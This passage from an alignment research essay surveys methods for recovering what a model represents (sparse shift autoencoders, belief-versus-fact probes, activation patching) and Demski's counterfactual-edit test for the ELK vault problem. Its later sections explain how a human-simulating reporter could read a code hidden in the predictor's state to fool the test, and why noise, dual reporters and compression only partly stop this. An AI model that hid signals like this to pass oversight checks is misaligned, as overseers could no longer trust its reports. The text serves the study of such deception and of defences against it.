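where $V$ is the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs and $\delta_V$ lists their changes. A text may involve far more concepts than the embedding has numbers, so nobody could recover all of them from $z$. But concepts that never change within a pair cancel out of the difference, and only those in $V$ remain.

A *sparse shift autoencoder* compresses each difference to one number per varying concept and then rebuilds the difference, using a linear map plus a constant in each direction. Training also limits how many of the compressed numbers may differ from zero on average. Joshi and colleagues prove that the network recovers the change in every concept in $V$, up to order and linear scale, if:

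1. the linear representation hypothesis holds, and no combination of changes in $V$ cancels out in the embedding;
2. the changes across all pairs cover every direction;
3. for any two concepts in $V$, some pairs change the first but not the second, and some the second but not the first;
4. the sizes of the changes vary continuously, and no fixed relation links them;
5. the limit equals the true average number of changed concepts.

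Without the limit, the network recovers the changes only up to a linear mixture. The limit rules out mixtures because they make more numbers nonzero. Suppose a third of the pairs change only a text's language, a third only its tone, and a third both. On average, 1.33 concepts change per pair. If the network replaces language with the sum of language and tone, a pair that changes only the tone changes two numbers, and the average rises to 1.67.

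The fourth condition would be a problem in the vault. When someone moves the diamond in front of a working camera, $W$ and $E$ change by the same amount, so the sparsest description of the pair has only one variable changing. If most pairs are of this kind or have looped footage, the network learns $W$ and the picture's error, $E - W$. If moved-diamond and frozen-picture pairs are both more common than looped pairs, it learns $E$ and $E - W$, and no variable for the diamond.

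The team tested the method on embeddings from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The table gives the average correlation between the learned variables and the true concepts. An ordinary sparse autoencoder compresses single embeddings instead of differences and has no such guarantee. A *linear probe* is a linear formula fitted to labelled examples.

| Texts | Sparse shift autoencoder | Ordinary sparse autoencoder (GemmaScope) | Linear probe with labels |
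|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changed per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Flattering the user | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusing requests | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Pairs help most when the concepts are correlated, which is encouraging because $W$ and $E$ are also correlated. The gains are smaller on realistic texts, and the labelled probe does much better on three of the four collections. Some of the tested concepts, such as whether a word is English or French, don't vary continuously, so they seem to violate the fourth condition.

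The learned directions were useful for *steering*, or adding a direction to the activations to change a model's output. An English-to-French direction that the network learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects. Directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better on that test than simple baselines. But when the team gave their network more variables than there were varying concepts, steering improved even though the correlations with the true concepts fell substantially, so successful steering is weak evidence that a direction isolates one concept.

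### Recovery without matched texts

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, recover only the concepts a researcher cares about. They define a simple concept as a direction $a$ in the latent space. All the data with the same value $b$ of the concept satisfy

$$\langle a, z\rangle = b ,$$

which describes a flat slice of the space, or *affine subspace*. The researcher collects one general dataset and several filtered ones, for instance pictures of dark red objects. The filtering may be imprecise, provided that its errors are Gaussian. To recover $n$ concepts up to order, scale and shift, she typically needs $n + 2$ datasets, and for any two concepts, one of the datasets must filter on the first but not the second. Five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions need about 7 datasets, where most earlier theorems would need about 1,000.

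With this, someone interested only in the diamond would not have to recover everything else a model represents. But a person who filters reports by whether the diamond is safe can only go by what she believes, so the theorem would recover her belief about the diamond.

The team also used pairs of true and false answers to the same questions to make the language model LLaMA more truthful. They argue that averaging the differences in activations leaves the direction for truth, because other differences cancel out if the pairs are diverse. On a multiple-choice test, steering along the average raised accuracy from 25.7 to 28.8 percent, and giving more weight to pairs similar to the current question raised it to 29.5 percent. The team assumes that the model already represents truth linearly, so the theorem doesn't establish that this direction is truth. Averaging also can't remove a difference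 that always accompanies truth, so if the true answers are always more cautious, the average includes caution.

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) groups texts by how a model responds to them. In the paper's example, a model predicts from a biography whether someone has a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants its answer depends on gender. The theorem assumes that changing each concept alone can switch the model between at least one pair of response groups, and that the concepts affect the log probabilities of the responses linearly. The training procedure searches for texts from different groups that differ in only one learned variable, and so constructs its own approximate pairs.

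This gave a disentanglement score of 0.86 with Llama-3.1-8B on real biographies with simulated responses. A network trained to reconstruct the data and predict the responses, but not to look for such pairs, scored 0.05. In a study of real refusals, the team interpreted the two learned variables as harmfulness and topic, but had no true values to check them against.

The method would probably not help with a human simulator, because it keeps only the information needed to predict a model's responses. If those responses depend only on what an observer would conclude, the method does not need to keep the diamond's actual position.

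In the *concept modulation models* of Yi and colleagues, a condition, such as a text's required style, determines the distribution of concepts, and the concepts generate the text. Suppose two such models agree on plain, French and formal texts, but neither was fitted to formal French texts. They must also agree on formal French if the log density ratio for the combination is always the sum of the separate log ratios for French and formal, apart from a constant. If the two conditions interact, the models may disagree.

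### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes can separate true statements from false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with decoders that use only a statement's wording. A probe trained on "larger than" comparisons of numbers and tested on "smaller than" comparisons was right 7 percent of the time for a model with 13 billion parameters and 55 percent for one with 70 billion. Probes trained on both datasets scored 97 percent on statements about Spanish translations for both models, while the wording-only decoders scored 49 percent.

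A score of 7 percent is far below chance, so the first probe must have learned something that reverses between the datasets. It may have tracked whether the first number was bigger, which makes a statement true in one dataset and false in the other. When a probe is trained on both datasets, a bigger first number no longer predicts whether the statement is true, just as the picture no longer predicts whether the diamond is there when the footage is looped.

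In these statements, truth is still correlated with what informed people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares claims that people of a past era believed with claims that were false for that era, a contrast that could separate truth from belief. There is reason to expect a model playing someone from the era to treat the two kinds of claim differently even when both are false.

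### Stories in which a character cannot see

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses simple stories in which one detail can be changed at a time. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The story may also state whether Bob can observe Carla's actions. The model must say what Bob believes the cup contains, or answer "unknown" if he has no belief about it.

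Two versions of a story make a useful pair if they differ only in whether Bob can see Carla. The cup contains coffee in both, but Bob's evidence differs.

The team ran a model on both versions and copied some of its activations from one run into the other, a procedure known as *activation patching*. They used 80 pairs that the model answered correctly, and their main model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The swaps, all from the version in which Bob can see to the one in which he can't, aimed to change the answer from "unknown" to "coffee":

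| Activations copied | Layers at which the swap changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer words | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither single swap worked. Prakash and colleagues infer that the network places matching markers at the visibility sentence and at the question, and uses the match to fetch information about what Bob saw. They call this a *lookback*, and it fails when only one marker is replaced because the two no longer match.

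Another experiment shows how the network retrieves its answer. In the original story, the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink. The team copied last-token activations from a story with new drinks, in which the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. Copying them from layers after 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 pairs. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 consistently changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story, which was correct in neither story. The activations at those layers apparently encoded which drink to look up, but not yet its name.

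The "beer" result is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, since few other explanations would predict an answer that is wrong in both stories. The exact information the visibility lookback fetches remains unclear. The experiments also concern only characters' beliefs, so they don't show how a model keeps a belief separate from a conflicting fact.

### Belief and fact in the same text

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and asked both what Anna thinks and what is true. They searched for a small set of directions in the activations that controlled the answer.

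The directions that carried the answer to belief questions also carried the answer to questions about reality. On the reality questions, they had 87 to 95 percent of the effect of directions trained for those questions. The belief directions seem to hold a colour without marking it as believed or true. Steele and colleagues call them a *value slot*.

Other directions, at the end of the question, select which colour the model reports. The team tested these by copying them from a text about a different object with a different colour. In all 90 test cases for each model, the answer switched between the cup's believed colour and its true colour, and never to the colour from the other text. Belief and reality have separate selectors, and using the wrong one produced at most 16 percent of the effect in the main tests. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief selector reduced accuracy on belief questions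 from 96 percent to zero, and deleting the reality selector reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100 to 2 percent.

A researcher who had asked only about Anna's beliefs could easily have mistaken the value slot for a belief variable. The result also raises a problem for applying the identifiability theorems, because the activations at the end of a question may not determine both $W$ and $E$ if they mainly hold the answer to that question. A researcher might have to record activations at several words. In one model, a linear probe at the colour words perfectly distinguished colours in the clause about belief from colours in the clause about reality.

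The texts came from a few templates, and the models had 7 or 14 billion parameters. The smaller Qwen models met the team's accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of texts, but the larger Qwen model met them on all five.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, used facts that the text doesn't state. A system of AI agents designed and ran the experiments. In one example, the prompt mentions James's belief that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, while the model should know from its training data that it is in New Jersey. The agents looked for the *attention heads*, the components that move information between words, on which each kind of answer depended. Switching them off in Pythia-1B, a small model, had these effects on accuracy:

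| Heads switched off | Questions about the person's belief | Questions about the fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% |
| One head important for beliefs | 34% | 71% |
| Three heads important for facts | 100% | 21% |

Switching off random heads had little effect. Without the three heads for facts, the model probably repeated James's belief whichever question it was asked, which would explain both numbers in the last row. Amplifying the heads that suited each question raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in a smaller Pythia model but only 3.5 points in a larger one.

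Representations of belief may be less stable than representations of fact. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes decoded a character's belief and the actual facts separately. The representations of the facts were fairly stable, but those of the belief changed with irrelevant details of the prompt.

### From a character to a grader

These experiments show that a network can use partly separate mechanisms for what is true and for what someone believes. The vault problem is harder because an AI system guarding a vault would have to infer a theft that no text describes. The stories in the experiments state their facts outright, and Wang and colleagues used facts that people know and write about. The system might represent a theft it inferred differently from facts like these.

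The observer also differs. A story names Anna and states what she believes or can see, but the person who grades a model's answers usually doesn't appear in the prompt. The model would have to infer from its training what the grader can see and how she reasons, so a direction that selects Anna's belief may not select the grader's.

A grader who speaks may also affect what looks like the model's representation of truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a study of two language models in dialogue, in which one model's assertion could shift the other's linear representation of whether a claim was true. Such a shift may be reasonable, because another speaker's claim is evidence. But it is a problem if the model has better evidence of its own, because a readout of "truth" would then depend partly on what the observer said.

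The stories also do not show which variable a reporter trained on human judgments would use, because each question makes clear whether it is about the belief or the fact.

### What fixes the meaning of a feature?

A *feature* is a direction or group of directions in a network's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often claim to know what a feature means when their evidence supports something weaker. They use Pearl's ladder to distinguish three kinds of evidence about why a model refuses a request:

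- An association shows that certain activations predict refusal. It doesn't show that the model uses them to decide.
- An intervention shows that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. Other activations might have the same effect, and the result may not hold for new prompts.
- A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as a harmful request that the model answered, and what change in its activations would have made it refuse.

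On their account, neither of the first two kinds of evidence can determine a feature's meaning precisely. Even counterfactual evidence has to include the right variation. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the paired texts, a sparse shift autoencoder won't recover them separately.

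In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the team found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They classified the claims by verbs such as "encodes", which authors may use loosely, so the study is better evidence about how the papers were worded than about whether their results were mistaken.

The argument about counterfactuals needs a qualification, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else held fixed, which nobody can do with a night in a vault. This gives her an exact counterfactual about the activation, but she can't conclude from it that the change altered only the concept she had in mind. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when activation patching gives a proper counterfactual.

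Neel Nanda and others defend a more pragmatic approach, judging a method by its success on well-chosen test tasks rather than by whether it finds the true variables. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail at the real goal. For example, success on undisturbed nights doesn't rule out that the method has found a readout of the picture.

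The reply is persuasive, but tests are still needed because the theorems rest on assumptions about language models that are hard to check. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this about their own sparsity assumption.

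## Could a model supply the counterfactual pairs itself?

An operator can stage only known kinds of tampering, but the predictor, the network that forecasts what the camera will show, may represent others. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski therefore proposed getting the pairs from the predictor. A researcher would edit the predictor's internal state so that it describes a different night, then check whether the reporter's answers fit the edit. The proposal won one of the 32 prizes in the Alignment Research Center's contest.

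Because the scheme uses the predictor's internal state, it falls outside the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues.

### The procedure

Demski starts from an idea about what a model's variables refer to. A variable stands for the diamond's position if changing it has the same consequences in the model as moving the diamond has in the vault. A reporter that understands the predictor should then be able to change the diamond's position in the predictor's state as well as read it. The procedure tests this:

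1. Run the predictor on a night when the diamond is clearly safe, and ask the reporter a set of questions.
2. Choose one question and a different answer, such as "no" to "Is the diamond in the vault?"
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer. Either the reporter proposes the change or a separate search finds it.
4. Recalculate everything that the predictor computes from the changed part.
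5. Reset the reporter, so that it keeps no record of the request, and give it the altered state as if it came from a real night.
6. Ask it more questions, and penalize it if its answers are implausible given the request.

The third step requires the smallest change, so that unrelated facts stay the same. A theft should affect what is in the thief's bag but not the weather.

The most revealing request is for a state in which the diamond has been stolen but the predicted video is unchanged. A direct translator would report the theft, but a human simulator would report that the diamond is safe. The researcher would know that the simulator's report is wrong because she asked for a state with a theft.

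She has an advantage over someone who secretly tampers with the vault and labels the result, because she specifies only the outcome and doesn't need to understand how the theft works. Her request also appears nowhere in the footage or the proposed actions, so a reporter that simulates a person with only that information can't take it into account.

But her knowledge is only as good as the edit. She never sees an empty vault. She knows only that the edit made the reporter say "no", and a bad reporter may say "no" for the wrong reason. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the predictor's state stores the diamond's position $W$, the position in the picture $E$, and a spare number $M$ that is zero on every real night. The researcher asks for the smallest edit that raises the reporter's answer by 1 centimetre. Measure an edit by the square root of the sum of its squared changes,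 and ignore the recalculation in step 4:

| Reporter's answer | Smallest edit | Smallest edit with the picture unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | Raise $W$ by 1 | Raise $W$ by 1 |
| $\tfrac12 W + \tfrac12 E$ | Raise $W$ and $E$ by 1 each | Raise $W$ by 2 |
| $E$ | Raise $E$ by 1 | None exists |
| $E + 100M$ | Raise $M$ by about 0.01 | Raise $M$ by 0.01 |

If the picture is allowed to change, the reporter in the third row meets the request without the diamond moving. Requiring an unchanged picture excludes that reporter. The reporter that relies half on the picture then needs a larger edit than the one that reads the diamond. But the reporter in the last row, which is also a human simulator, needs the smallest edit of all.

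### A mark in the altered state

The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample like the last row. The reporter checks a fixed part of the predictor's state, called the "signal". On real nights the signal looks normal, and the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the request, such as "the diamond is gone". It then answers like a person who has watched the video and been told to imagine the diamond is gone.

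These answers are plausible, so the reporter passes. Resetting the reporter doesn't help, because the code is in the predictor's state, not the reporter's memory. Writing the code can also be a much smaller change than altering everything a theft would affect, so a search for the smallest change will find it.

One reply is to penalize a reporter that always relies on the same activation, but the code may be spread over many activations. Another is to add random noise to the altered state in the hope of erasing the code, but noise is less effective when the code is spread out. Suppose the code adds 1 to a single activation, and the noise in each activation is independent with a standard deviation of 1. A reporter that checks whether this activation exceeds 0.5 misses the code 31 percent of the time. If the code adds 1 to each of a hundred activations and the reporter checks whether their average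 exceeds 0.5, it misses the code less than once in a million times.

Developers could add noise and also penalize edits that change many activations, which would discourage this kind of repetition. But if a genuine edit has to change thousands of activations, a code repeated a hundred times still incurs a smaller penalty. The noise can also degrade a direct translator's answers, which may depend on fine details of the state.

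A third reply uses two reporters, one to make the edit and the other to answer the questions. The second can't use a code it has never learned. However, reporters with similar training may learn the same code. If the answers are wrong, the researcher learns only that at least one reporter failed.

She could also compress the altered state before the second reporter reads it, keeping only what it needs to answer questions. This would remove a code stored in an otherwise unused number, but it might not remove one hidden in a detail that affects the predicted video. If the two reporters and the compressor are trained together, training also favours codes that survive compression. These measures make a code harder to pass on but don't rule it out.

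The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a different strategy that might help detect such codes. The strategy is to find the normal reason why the predicted video shows the diamond, then check whether that reason still applies. It should no longer apply after a genuine edit that removes the diamond but not its picture, but it should still apply after an edit that only writes a code, because the predictor's calculations still place the diamond in the vault. Such reasons are difficult to find inside a large network.

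### Edits that are too large

The predictor is easiest to edit if each of the reporter's answers depends on a few fixed variables. The Alignment Research Center doubts this is possible in general. A predictor might store claims about the world in some internal language, in a list whose order depends on when it detected each fact. A reporter would then have to draw on many parts of the predictor's state, and no small, clean edit would remove the diamond.

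Steele and colleagues found that existing language models represented a cup's colour in the same directions for questions about belief and questions about reality. Overwriting the colour in those directions could change the answers to both, which is a reason for caution.

A reporter that proposes its own edits may also propose a larger edit than necessary. For example, it could make the predicted video show an empty pedestal. A human simulator would then correctly report the theft, because a person watching the video would see it. A penalty on large edits helps only if it outweighs the benefit of passing the later questions. Requiring the video to stay the same is a better safeguard against this edit, because the researcher can compare the two videos herself.

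### Changing the inputs instead

In online discussions of the proposal, someone asked whether the researcher could change only the predictor's inputs (the recent footage and the proposed actions) instead of editing its state directly. The answer was that this is a special case of the original scheme, since inputs affect the reporter only through the predictor's state. Nobody raised any problems beyond those that already affect edits to the state, though the changes may have to be larger.

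The loss could be serious for the most important request, which is for a state in which the diamond is gone and the video is unchanged. To get that state, the researcher would need a series of actions that removes the diamond and fools the camera. If nobody can find such an attack, she can't make the pair this way. An edit to the internal state could in principle produce that state without the attack.

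In return, she obtains only states that the predictor reaches from some input, so a spare activation that is zero for every input can't carry a code. The inputs themselves could still carry one, for instance in a meaningless flicker in the footage.

A later proposal, *Auditing LMs with Counterfactual Search*, which cites Demski's idea, searches for changed inputs. In its example, a model has to say whether a research paper is trustworthy. The paper claims that a transformer can't solve certain planning tasks without writing out its reasoning. The model knows that a small change to how the transformer encodes word positions would refute this, but human reviewers would miss it, so a model that simulates them approves the paper. The search looks for a changed paper $x'$ that maximizes

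$$\log P(y' \mid x') + \log P(x' \mid x) - \log P(x') ,$$

where $x$ is the original paper and $y'$ is a different verdict. The first term favours papers that would change the model's verdict. The other two favour papers that become much easier to predict once the model has read the original. If the search finds the version with the new encoding, the model must either reject it, which is inconsistent with its first verdict, or approve a claim that anyone can disprove by running the code.

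The proposal calls these changes "evidential", in contrast to Demski's causal ones. An evidential change may bring other changes with it. For example, a version of the paper with a newer encoding was probably written later, so it may contain other new methods too, and a person comparing the versions could miss the difference that matters.

In the vault, the same problem can make a pair useless. On the night when the diamond is at 2 centimetres and the picture shows 2.1, looping footage that shows 0 changes the picture but leaves the diamond at 2. If the researcher instead asks for a probable night on which the picture shows 0, she will most likely get one with a working camera and the diamond within a few millimetres of 0. Pairing that night with the original gives her something close to a moved-diamond pair, which she can't use to distinguish a readout of the diamond from a readout of the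 picture.

The search can also find adversarial inputs, which score well without meaning anything to the model. It has been tried only on a small scale so far. GPT-4 rewrote a passage 25 times in another author's style, and the search picked out a version that revealed some features of that style. *Auditing LMs with Counterfactual Search* does not treat this as strong evidence for the method. Pona et al. point out in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that changing individual words sometimes produces biased or meaningless counterfactuals, because a word's meaning can shift with its context. They change high-level features of a text or an action instead.

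The two approaches can be combined by using pairs of inputs to compute an edit to the model's state. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses prompts that ask the same question with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. The average difference in activations between the two versions is a direction that can be added to or subtracted from the model's state. As in a pair with looped footage, the fact stays the same while the misleading evidence changes. But the direction may also reflect anything else that regularly accompanies a suggestion, such as a longer prompt.

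### How an edit differs from a counterfactual pair

An edited state can violate several conditions of Brehmer and colleagues' theorem.

**The noise terms.** Whether the other noise terms stay fixed depends on how the predictor calculates. One predictor might work forwards, computing the diamond's position first and adding the camera's vibration to get the picture. Another might work backwards, inferring the diamond's position from the picture. Here is what happens when the researcher edits one number on the same night and recalculates:

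| Edit | Predictor that works forwards | Predictor that works backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Set the diamond to 7 | Picture changes to 7.1 | Picture stays at 2.1 |
| Set the picture to 0 | Diamond stays at 2 | Diamond changes to about 0 |

The first predictor produces the pairs that the theorem describes if it reuses tonight's vibration. If it averages over possible vibrations instead, the picture changes to 7.0 rather than 7.1. In the second predictor, editing the diamond gives the same result as freezing the picture, and editing the picture also moves the diamond. A researcher who doesn't know the order of the calculations could easily mistake one kind of pair for another.

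There is some evidence that models continue calculating from an edited value. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to track a stored value. After the experimenters overwrote that value, the model applied the known update rule to the new one. They couldn't repeat the full test on tasks about words, which have no such rule.

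The theorem requires a perfect intervention, in which the variable's new value is independent of its old one. Asking for the smallest change usually gives an imperfect intervention. Suppose the pedestal extends 3 centimetres on either side of its middle, and the researcher asks for a state in which the diamond is off it. The smallest edit would move a diamond at 2 to just beyond 3, and a diamond at −2 to just beyond −3, so the new position depends on the old one. She could avoid this by asking for a randomly chosen position. Adding a fixed vector to the activations is also an imperfect intervention, because the result still depends on the original state.

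The request for a missing diamond and an unchanged video resembles a frozen-picture pair, so it isn't atomic and the theorem doesn't cover it. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, offers a more general framework for relating a network's detailed calculations to a simpler causal model. The framework includes perfect and imperfect interventions and broader changes to the rules for each variable.

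The theorem doesn't cover states outside the range of the mixing function, which no real input could produce. A reporter may answer correctly on these states and wrongly on real nights, or the reverse. The spare number $M$ is an extreme case because any edit to it gives such a state.

Experimenters have partial checks for this. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) edits activations along a direction that predicts a model's answer, then compares the effect with that of equally strong edits in random directions. If the answers changed only because the activations had become abnormal, both kinds of edit should change the answers about equally often. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* also scales its edits to the size of a change that ordinary inputs cause. A code in a spare activation could pass both checks, since it can be small and works only in one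 direction.

The closest existing practice to requesting an edit in words uses a *natural language autoencoder*, in which one network describes an activation in text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) took 35 points where a small reasoning model was about to doubt its work and edited the descriptions to predict the next step of the solution instead. It then rebuilt the activations from the original and edited texts and averaged the differences between them to get a single direction. Adding this direction at paragraph breaks shortened the model's output on a set of school mathematics problems by 45.8 percent and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

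The edit therefore had roughly the intended effect, but it was far from minimal. The added vector was as long as the activation, and on hard problems the model switched to Chinese in 37 percent of its attempts. The rebuilt activations captured only about 30 percent of the variance in the model's reasoning states, and the descriptions sometimes included invented details. Vitenko was trying to shorten reasoning, not to test whether a reporter tells the truth, so his experiment doesn't show whether Demski's procedure would expose a human simulator.
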